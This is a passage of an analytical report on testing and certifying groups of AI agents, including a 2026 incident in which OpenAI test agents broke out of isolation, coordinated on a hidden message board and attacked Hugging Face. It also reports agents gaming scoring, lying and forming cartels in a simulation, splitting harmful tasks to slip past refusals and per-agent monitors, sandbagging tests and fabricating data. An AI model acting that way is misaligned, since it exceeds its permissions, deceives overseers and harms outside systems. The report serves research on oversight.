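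In the model, a better warning sign is how much the agents' records vary before any roles form. The variance for each possible role is proportional to 1/(1 − Λ), where Λ is that role's gain, so it is twice its baseline at a gain of 0.5 and 20 times its baseline at 0.95. However, roles that are still far from appearing have only a small effect on the variance. Shortly before the first role appears, the variances for the later roles differ by 7% between the two populations above, while an estimate of one variance from 100 agents is typically off by about 14%. The observer also needs the operator's records, and Puelma Touzel notes that the operator has no incentive to provide them.

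The evidence for all this consists of equations and simulations, one of them with 2,500 agents. Nobody has yet tested the model on groups of language-model agents. It assumes honest records, a fixed list of situations, a reward for taking opposite roles, and a large population whose members constantly change partners. Puelma Touzel warns that language models depart from rational choice in ways that such theories do not capture. The model makes an invisible transition conceivable but does not indicate how likely one is.

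The transition would not necessarily bring a new capability either, because every agent could go or defer from the start. A coordinated pair averages 4 points, better than 2.5, but one agent choosing both moves would do just as well. In Riedl's guessing game, too, prompts that gave agents more distinct roles did not make groups of GPT-4.1 win more often.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a group of agents from its records. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had separate tasks, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and attacked outside systems. An unreleased research model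 was responsible for most of the activity.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the incident independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board over five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they mainly hoped to learn how to fool the scoring system. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

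People at OpenAI saw signs of the communication well before the attack. OpenAI reports that one team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that responders traced an alert on 27 June to agents using a message board, and that staff decided the evaluation could continue. Engineers later rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

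A graph of interactions would have revealed this cluster quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. The total volume would have been misleading, because more than a million of the roughly 1.2 million entries Wijk and colleagues worked with were fragments of fewer than 6,000 files.

### More attempts or a new capability?

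OpenAI writes that sharing work and computing power took the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Wijk and colleagues likewise think the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself, but they add that it is hard to know how difficult these milestones were without further experiments. The investigators believed they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing analysing it. These records could not show how agents would have performed alone.

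The number of agents explains part of the result. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and a rare discovery becomes likely with enough attempts. Sharing discoveries can matter far more when a job has several steps. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries in order, and an agent has one chance in 1,000 of making each. An agent working alone has a one in a billion chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 separate agents succeeds is about one in a million. If the 1,200 agents share every discovery and all try the next step, they have a 70% chance at each step and a 34% chance of completing all three.

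The Hugging Face attack partly had this structure. One agent found working login details and shared them, and others built on its later discoveries to get further into the company's systems. In contrast, when Anthropic used 45 agents to search for software flaws, the agents did not rely directly on one another's work. The calculation probably exaggerates the benefit, because discoveries are not independent. The agent that found the login details also found the first way into Hugging Face's systems, so an able agent may make several discoveries alone.

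One agent with good notes and as many attempts as the whole group could also complete the three steps, but it would take much longer. Time matters in an attack because defenders respond. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that parallel work therefore helps a real attack more than it helps a search for separate flaws. Anderson thinks the shared discoveries may have let the agents carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed.

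The clearest example of a group capability was a much smaller achievement. Agents tried to find out what the scoring system did after they submitted an answer, but each agent's run ended on submission. Some agents therefore gave up their own chances of success and arranged for information to reach the others afterwards. At least one revealed a small detail of the scoring this way. Neither a lone agent nor any number of unconnected agents could have used that information during the test. The agents had the necessary skills, and the message board let one agent benefit from what happened after another's run had ended.

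During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents failed in their larger project of finding a general way to fool the scoring system. OpenAI was not running the check that the agents were trying to evade.

### Greater willingness to act

A group can also do more harm than its members because its agents become more willing to try. Researchers call the tendency to do something a propensity, as opposed to the capability to do it. As a rough rule,

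observed rate = share of occasions on which an agent tries × success rate when it tries.

If an agent attempts a break-in on 2% of occasions and succeeds in half of its attempts, an observer sees successful break-ins on 1% of occasions. If the presence of other agents raises the attempt rate to 80%, the observer sees them on 40% of occasions, even though the agent is no better at breaking in.

There is some evidence that this happened in the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI describes a second agent that stopped over doubts about harming real systems, then resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead. A few agents refused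 to take part.

However, the high rate of participation does not show how much the board changed the agents. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade. To measure the board's effect, researchers would have to take agents about to discover it and hide it from half of them.

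The agents' stated reasons also suggest that many saw the attack as a means to their own ends. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 had accepted an assignment or a share of the work, and 21 wanted to help the others. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

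Willingness also depends on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. The model was the same, so the lower rate does not indicate a loss of skill, although the different software may also have removed some opportunities.

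A group can even act harmfully without any agent becoming more willing to cause harm. Anderson cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers used its Claude model to split the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to separate agents. An agent that saw the whole plan might have refused, and that refusal would have reflected a propensity. Dividing the work bypassed this propensity by hiding each task's purpose.

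### Cheating that spreads between agents

Controlled experiments can measure the effect of other agents directly. Anderson cites a 2026 study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues examined how misaligned ideas and behaviour spread between agents. They found the risk easy to reduce for now, though Anderson thinks the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread.

Suppose an experimenter gives agents tasks that they could pass by cheating, and randomly selects some of them to watch a teammate cheat successfully first. If the selected agents then cheat on 90% of tasks and the others on 5%, the teammate's example almost certainly caused the difference, because the two groups were separated only by chance. The Hugging Face records don't allow this comparison, because the agents on the message board had found it themselves rather than being assigned to it at random.

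An evaluator who counted only successful cheats could easily mistake this for an emergent capability. If the threshold were 50%, agents with a cheating teammate would meet it and lone agents would not. But the lone agents in this case sometimes cheat too, so at least some of them already know how. If the teammate's example also led agents to cheat on quite different tasks, that would suggest a change in willingness, because a trick copied from one task will not always work on another.

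But watching a teammate cheat can also teach an agent a new method, which would be a real gain in capability. An evaluator could separate the two effects by testing agents alone, giving some explicit permission to cheat but no method, and giving others the method without showing them a teammate using it. If permission alone raises the cheating rate to 90%, the agents already had the ability. If only the agents given the method succeed, the teammate was supplying information.

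The same tests would help after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If each agent can carry out the attack alone once it has permission, evaluators should have been able to find the danger by testing single agents properly. Separating the agents would then stop them from encouraging one another, but any one of them could still carry out the attack.

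## What do existing rules and assurance methods check?

Most existing checks examine a single AI model or agent. European law places duties on the developers of powerful models. Roboticists have developed a way to argue that a whole swarm of robots is safe, and a report for the Australian government describes how organisations could test groups of AI agents. But none of the main schemes has an outside body confirm what a group of language-model agents can do.

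These schemes also differ in who makes the judgement and whether the law requires it. In mandatory certification, an authorised body must approve a product before anyone may sell it, as with new passenger aircraft. In voluntary assurance, a developer gathers evidence that a system meets certain requirements, sometimes with an outside reviewer. In self-reporting, the developer publishes its own test results. A law can also impose duties on developers without requiring a certificate, as EU law does for powerful models.

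### The EU test for powerful models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently, and a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. According to CSET, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

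The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the legal test for classifying a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The test did not change when amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, a date reported by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

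The criterion is therefore capability, and training computation only creates a presumption. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that this level will change as models improve.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold of 10²⁵. However, the threshold applies to each model's training separately, so a thousand copies of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations are still below it when they work together. Four different models trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations each are also below it, although their combined training exceeds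 10²⁵.

The European Commission can put a model in this class even if it falls below the threshold. *Annex 13* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, starting with the model's size, training data and training computation. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or tool use can also be decisive.

A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines call training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allow exceptions above and below the threshold. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

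### Contesting the presumption

The guidelines and the European Commission's *Article 52* set out how a provider can argue that the presumption is wrong for its model.

1. Before the main training run, the provider estimates how much computation the model will need. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. One way is to show that it falls short of the most advanced models, using benchmark results or forecasts of them.
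3. The Commission decides whether this evidence clearly calls the presumption into question. The burden of producing it lies with the provider.
4. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts, they end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A provider cannot justify an exception by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because under the guidelines the model still poses the risk. The test therefore concerns what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do.

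Providers may have to make their case before training is complete. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, states that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release. This applies especially to what many copies can do together, because customers decide how to connect them. The guidelines strongly advise providers to describe the tools they expect a model to use, but the comparison the guidelines use is with other models. A provider could plausibly succeed with single-agent benchmark results alone.

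### Where groups fit into the Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission says that an agent usually contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an "AI system", so the rules for both can apply.

For models, the main practical guide is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission describes as a "voluntary tool" for showing compliance. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models "and not AI systems", and following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the law. But signatories recognise that a risk assessment should also consider the surrounding system, other software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

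A company whose product starts teams of agents can certainly foresee that agents will act in groups, so on a fair reading it should assess those groups. But the company chooses how many risk scenarios to develop and in how much detail. Signatories agree to review their safety procedures at least once a year, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident with their own or a similar model casts doubt on those procedures. The attack on Hugging Face could be grounds for an early review at OpenAI and at other companies.

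The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request a model's weights, source code and access to the computers that run it, and to specify how fast that access must be. It can appoint independent experts, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These powers look sufficient for an experiment with hundreds of connected agents, but the regulation does not require one because it too deals with evaluations of models.

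The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems come closer to covering groups. If a company sells four agents as a single tool for screening job applicants, the tool is probably one AI system, and the company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. For hiring and most other sensitive uses, the provider does this assessment itself, without certification by an outside body. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. If agents from several companies interact online, it is much less clear who would have to assess the group.

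### Assurance for robot swarms

Engineers have thought about groups of robots for longer. In a swarm, each robot responds to what it senses nearby, and the swarm's behaviour arises from these responses. *AEROS* (unrelated to the modular robot software of the same name) points out that ISO standards cover the safety of individual service and industrial robots but not of swarms. To fill this gap, it proposes AERoS, a process adapted from an earlier one for machine learning.

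The first of its six stages identifies hazards for the whole swarm and describes its surroundings. The second turns the hazards into measurable requirements, and the third specifies which conditions the tests must cover and what information each robot may have. The last three are modelling the behaviour, verifying the model and deploying the swarm. Each stage ends with a written argument that links the evidence to a claim about safety, and together these arguments form a safety case. This assurance is voluntary, since no authority issues a certificate.

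The worked example is a swarm of robots that stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. One requirement is that the swarm must have fewer than one high-speed collision a day when nothing is broken. Another is that fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. A robot within three metres of a guest must also move slower than 0.25 metres per second. A specialist in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in a simulation of a room four metres square.

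Some of these requirements would be very hard to test, even though they give precise numbers. For instance, one limits the rise in high-speed collisions to 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Confirming this would take millions of collisions, and the first requirement allows less than one a day.

AERoS also uses "emergent" for behaviour that nobody programmed directly, whether or not a single robot could do the same. For example, one robot can block a fire exit just as several can. In the first stage, developers are asked to describe what they gain by using many robots, but none of the published requirements involves comparing the swarm with a single robot. The process can therefore show that a group stays within safe limits without showing that it has an emergent capability.

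### Model checking, simulation and physical trials

A follow-up by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested a version of the cloakroom with five robots and three carriers for coats. The robots must never enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one at a time may enter a buffer zone around it. The follow-up also kept the 10% limit on robots standing still, which means that none of the five may stand still, because one robot is 20% of the swarm.

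Abeywickrama and colleagues combined four kinds of evidence:

- a mathematical model of the whole swarm
- 1,000 runs of a simple simulation, each covering 200 seconds
- 10 runs of a more realistic simulation, which included friction and collisions
- trials with real robots, running the same code as the realistic simulation

They analysed the mathematical model by model checking, in which a program examines every state that the model can reach, whereas a simulation samples only some of the ways events could unfold. In the model, each robot is searching for a carrier, picking one up, dropping one off, or avoiding an obstacle during one of these three activities. Each robot can therefore be in one of six states, and five robots have 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations. But the model records only how many robots are in each state, which reduces the number to 252. For 100 robots, this reduces the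 number from about 10⁷⁸ to 97 million.

Model checking proves properties of the model, which may differ from the real swarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore took the model's probabilities from the simulations and used the physical trials as a further check. Each method can reveal mistakes in the others, but having only ten realistic runs is a weakness. Even if no robot had blocked the exit in any of them, this would rule out only rates above 26% per run, at 95% confidence. A thousand runs of the simple simulation with no blocked exit would rule out rates above 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean roughly a one in four chance of a blocked exit during a five-hour event, which contains 90 periods of 200 seconds.

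### From robots to language-model agents

Much of the AERoS approach would work for AI agents. Its requirements apply to the group, cover behaviour when some members fail, and state the conditions under which they hold. The table pairs some of the cloakroom rules with invented equivalents for language-model agents.

| Rule for the robots | Possible rule for AI agents | Why it is harder to check |
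|---|---|---|
| Less than one high-speed collision a day | No unauthorised change to an outside system in a day | Someone has to decide what was authorised |
| Under 10% more stalled robots when half have motor faults | Under 10% more failed jobs when half the agents receive false data | False data can take endless forms |
| Communication only within five metres | Messages only through a logged channel | Agents may find another channel |
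| One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots | One trained person monitors 5 to 20 agents | Agents can act faster than a person can read |

The third row marks a basic difference between robots and AI agents. Short-range radio physically limits which robots can communicate. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, so evaluators have to test any limit on communication between AI agents instead of assuming it works.

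Model checking is the hardest part to transfer to language-model agents. The model of the swarm needs six states per robot, whereas a language-model agent's behavior can depend on anything it has read. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Engineers could check a simplified model, such as one that records only which agents have permission to make payments, but the result would not cover what the agents write to one another. Counting agents by state also treats them as interchangeable, which is reasonable for identical robots but not for agents with different roles, such as searching and programming.

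### The Australian report

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, deals directly with language-model agents. It offers guidance rather than rules and lets each organisation choose its own precautions. It sorts groups of agents by who governs them, which largely determines what anyone can test.

| Who governs the agents | What evaluators can test | Main gap |
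|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The whole group, in a closed test environment | Agents adapt and connections change after the test |
| Several organisations under shared rules | The whole group, if all of them take part | Each company can inspect only its own agents |
| No common authority | Their own agents against simulated strangers | The real strangers may behave differently |

For the first kind of group, the report recommends starting with a few agents with limited powers and gradually making the tests more realistic. Evaluators should also introduce faults, such as missing agents, delayed replies and corrupted results, to see whether the group contains the damage or spreads it.

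An incident from 2025 shows why a short test may not be enough. In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, an agent using OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Questioning each agent separately might have revealed o3's tendency to make things up, but probably not that a file in a shared folder would lead other agents to believe the invention.

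The report suggests making joint tests a condition of taking part when several companies' agents work together. Without them, a company can only test against stand-ins for the others' agents, such as copies of its own. In open environments, even a good test goes out of date because new agents arrive and existing ones change. Evaluators there know so little about future conditions that they have to rely more on what an agent can do than on what it tends to do.

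The Gradient Institute also consulted companies about current practice. By mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents across different parts of their business, although coding tools often started helper agents. Risk assessors were reluctant to approve agents whose possible actions nobody could list, so companies usually restricted the agents to fit existing procedures. This may well make the agents safer, but it avoids the evaluation problem more than it solves it.

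Certification schemes for agents do exist. The report cites AIUC-1, a voluntary private standard under which companies can have their AI agents certified. Among other things, it requires a log of everything the agents do. Such a log would help investigators find out which agent caused a failure, but it does not measure what a group of agents can do.

### System cards and government testing

Developers publish much of their safety testing in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anderson found in August 2026 that these cards contained almost no tests of groups of agents. The card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what several agents could do together. The only other test was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Developers have released several major models since, so this finding may be out of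 date.

Vending-Bench Arena mainly shows how an agent treats its rivals. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to business training and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training. These results are useful evidence about tendencies in a competitive setting, but not about group capabilities.

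Anthropic has published more revealing experiments, such as one in which 45 agents searched for software flaws, but it published them as research and not as a standard test for each new model. Even a system card that reported group scores would need a suitable baseline.

Monitoring has the same limitation as testing. Anderson cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that a monitor can miss a harmful task split into innocent-looking parts if it checks each agent's actions separately. To Anderson's knowledge, all current monitoring methods check each agent's actions separately.

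Governments have begun to examine AI agents, but mostly individually. The Australian report lists guidance from Singapore's IMDA, Australia's cybersecurity agency and its Five Eyes partners, and the security organisation OWASP as sources on governing single agents. It says evaluators still need new standards for testing groups of agents. The European Commission has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

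The UK's AI Security Institute came across group behaviour during cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anderson recounts that the institute announced in August 2026 that copies of the model had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and that some had used accounts that other agents had created.

Such contact can make a single agent's score meaningless. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts on its own, and an evaluator runs it 50 times. If the first success comes on the tenth run, and that run leaves the answer where all later runs find it, the evaluator will record 41 successes, or 82%. The agent will seem to have a capability that came from another copy's help, and any comparison between a group and that agent will be wrong. Even evaluators who aren't studying groups therefore have to make sure that supposedly separate runs cannot communicate.

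## Should certification require proof of the capability or accept a proxy?

A certificate for a group of agents could state that the group has a useful capability or that it lacks a dangerous one. A buyer who wants reliable financial reports should insist on direct evidence that the group has produced them. For a dangerous capability, direct evidence is enough to refuse a certificate, but failing to find it is not enough to grant one. Certifiers therefore also need proxies, which are easier to measure and indicate that a capability may be present. They will find it hard to decide how much weight to give a proxy when nobody has demonstrated the danger.

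### Showing that a capability is present or absent

If a group breaks into a test network, and does it again when evaluators repeat the test, it has the capability at some success rate above zero. Later failures may lower the estimated rate, but not to zero. Certifying a particular rate takes only a few more runs. For example, 14 successes in 14 independent runs show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is above 80%.

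Failures never settle the matter in this way. Suppose a group fails in all 300 independent runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

An attacker who makes 300 attempts with a group that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a success, and no number of runs lowers it to zero.

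Those runs also cover only one group. A hundred agents can form 75,287,520 groups of five, and running each group 300 times, at one minute per run, would take about 43,000 years. Evaluators could instead pick 300 of these groups at random, but even if they knew that all 300 were safe, up to 1% of the total, or about 750,000 groups, could still be dangerous.

Statistics of this kind account for bad luck but not for weak elicitation, where evaluators fail to draw out the best a system can do. CSET's warning that evaluations can reveal a capability but not its absence applies here. Later training can also change a system's capabilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. Much of the difference came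 from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Even a perfect test of GPT-4o would have revealed little about what this training could achieve.

Certifying a capability as emergent requires evidence that the group succeeds and that its members fail individually. Buyers and regulators usually need only the first, because they care about the group's success rate.

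### The case for demonstration

The main argument for requiring a demonstration is validity. A test in which a group of agents attacks a copy of a hospital's network measures nearly the same thing the hospital fears. A proxy measures something else, which may not predict the danger.

A debate between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 is an example. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often use an equivalent measure, pretraining loss, and lower values mean better prediction. The paper also suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

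Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and agreed that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training. But loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan noted that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the less capable model first.

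Requiring proof of the capability is also fairer to developers. If a group of agents carries out a break-in during a test, its developer can inspect the record, try to reproduce the break-in and argue that the test was unrealistic. If a regulator instead uses size as a proxy and restricts every group with more than 50 agents, the developer of a harmless group of 60 can only object to the rule. When dangerous systems are rare, most of the systems that even a good proxy flags are harmless.

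Supporters of proxies can reply that a test is also a stand-in for the real event. A copied network has no staff who notice something odd and unplug a server, so success there might not carry over to the real network. The copy might also have fewer weak points, which would make the test too reassuring.

A rule that requires demonstration also rewards developers for testing badly. If a developer gets a certificate unless someone demonstrates the danger, extra work on the agents' prompts can only hurt its chances. Certifiers can reduce this incentive by using outside testers and setting a minimum testing effort, ideally as much as a serious attacker would make.

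### The case for proxies

A direct test can find a capability only once a group has it, while a proxy may give an earlier warning and may also cover capabilities that nobody has thought to test. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that further transformative capabilities will appear as the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. Certification cannot require a demonstration of a task that nobody has named, which is probably the best argument for a general proxy.

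Groups might also show warning signs of their own, such as the growing variation in agents' records in Puelma Touzel's model. An operator that noticed this could change how agents find partners before any roles formed.

Proxies are also usually cheaper. A developer knows from its own accounts roughly how much computation a training run used, whereas analysing the records of the Hugging Face attack was costly on its own.

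A proxy can also be measured without creating the danger. The Hugging Face attack began during a test of hacking ability, whereas counting the agents or adding up their computation could not have harmed anyone.

However, checking that a proxy works requires some groups that really are dangerous. Suppose evaluators have 20 such groups and a proxy flags 18 of them. Its estimated sensitivity, the share of dangerous groups it flags, is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Evaluators would still need demonstrations, or harmless equivalents such as attacks on a mock network, for these 20 groups, though perhaps not for thousands of others. Nobody has tested Puelma Touzel's warning sign even on this scale.

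A proxy can also push developers towards riskier training methods. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan worries companies will do more reinforcement learning if limits apply only to pretraining. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to make a model behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

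### Computation and training loss

Some proxies measure a condition that the capability requires. For example, a group of agents with no route to any outside system cannot attack one. Other proxies, such as training computation, only correlate with the capability, so a low value makes danger less likely without ruling it out. A model needs some computation to become capable, but nobody knows the minimum, and better training methods keep lowering it.

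Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credits better algorithms for many of the recent gains. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the level at which the EU already presumes a model is powerful. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do.

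backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that these figures could weaken international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing centres. A reply on the same page points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Together, these points suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ would catch the largest models but miss some capable ones.

Pretraining loss is a closer proxy for capability than computation, because it takes better pretraining methods into account. But the capability of models with a given loss changes over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the best models gained 10 points a year,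 models at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, regulators would have to tighten any limit on loss regularly to keep the capability it allows from rising.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan argues that developers could easily raise a model's reported loss without making the model weaker. Accurately reported losses can also mislead, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 900 units. One divides the page into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, so their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the loss per character of the same text would remove this difference.

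Both measures have a more basic flaw for groups, because neither reflects how many copies of a model work together. The computation agents use while working is more relevant, because it limits how many attempts they can make and how many messages they can read. Evaluators could validate this proxy by running many groups with different amounts of computation and checking how well the amount predicts success at the dangerous task. An owner could evade a limit on this computation by dividing the agents among several cloud companies or switching to a more efficient model.

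### Agents, links and members' scores

Agents are easy to count in a closed system, but their number is a poor guide to what they can do. In Riedl's guessing game, each additional member lowered the group's chances, whereas the Hugging Face attackers probably benefited from their numbers because they could share rare discoveries. A validation study would have to vary the number of agents while keeping their total computation the same, because otherwise it would measure the effect of extra attempts.

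An agent count is also the easiest proxy to game. An owner can combine two agents into one that plays both roles. If the limit is 50, the owner can run two groups of 49 that share a folder.

Communication links are more useful because agents can't interact without them. If evaluators could be sure that 50 agents could not affect one another, they could rule out any danger from cooperation and consider only 50 separate attempts. But it is hard to be sure of this, as the cases of the Hugging Face attackers and the price-matching sellers illustrate.

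A high number of links is much weaker evidence, because a hundred agents could fill all 4,950 possible links between pairs with greetings. An owner who wanted a low count could send all messages through one central agent, which reduces the links to 99 while still letting every agent reach every other. Evaluators could test whether links predict a capability by blocking some at random and measuring how much the group's success rate falls.

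Members' scores are good evidence that a group is dangerous but poor evidence that it is safe. If one agent can break into the network alone, any group that includes it probably can too, unless the other members interfere. But a group might be able to do it even if no member can, which is the main point of Spera's theorem. If evaluators use a formula to predict a group's success from its members' scores, they could validate it on groups they didn't use to develop it.

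A developer can lower members' scores by testing the agents without their usual tools or with poor prompts. The agents might also do badly on purpose if they recognise a test, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a certificate could describe an agent's capabilities after any changes made since its original training. This matters for groups too, because the original model's score may greatly understate the capabilities of the agents that people connect.

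### Closure and synergy

A derived closure, the set of everything a group can reach under a list of rules, has an advantage over the other proxies because it concerns a specific capability. If the list of rules and the list of each agent's abilities were complete, the group could not do anything outside the closure, but neither list is likely to be complete. Evaluators could test the lists by running some groups that should have the capability according to the closure and some that should not. If a group succeeded when it should not have, either a rule was missing or an agent had more abilities than its owner had listed.

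A developer could cheat by leaving out one rule or describing an agent's tools too narrowly, since either can turn an unsafe result into a safe one. A regulator should therefore not rely on a list of rules and tools that the developer wrote alone.

Somebody could also introduce a danger gradually, by adding components that create new rules. Suppose a group has capabilities a, b and d. One new component lets it combine a and b to get c, which is harmless. Another lets it combine c and d to break into accounts. If an evaluator checks each component against the original list of capabilities, both look safe, because c isn't on that list. Checking the second component against the updated list reveals the danger. Spera shows that such a check takes only one run of the closure program. But finding the smallest set of additions that would make a safe system unsafe is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast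 way to do it.

Synergy scores are the weakest candidate for a proxy, because synergy alone did not predict success in Riedl's experiment. A validation study would have to show that synergy predicts the dangerous capability in new groups, beyond what the agents' budget and individual scores predict.

The score is also easy to change without changing the agents' ability. Suppose two agents have found a one-bit answer. If both record it, the records contain only redundancy. If one agent instead records a random bit and the other records the exclusive-or of that bit and the answer, neither record alone reveals anything about the answer, and the synergy is a full bit. A developer could raise the score this way to advertise teamwork, or lower it by copying every result into every agent's memory.

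### When a threshold becomes a target

All these tricks are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the agents are likely to game measures too. An advanced agent might slow its transactions just enough to avoid triggering an automatic halt. They recommend changing the measures often and hiding the exact triggers from participants, as financial auditors do.

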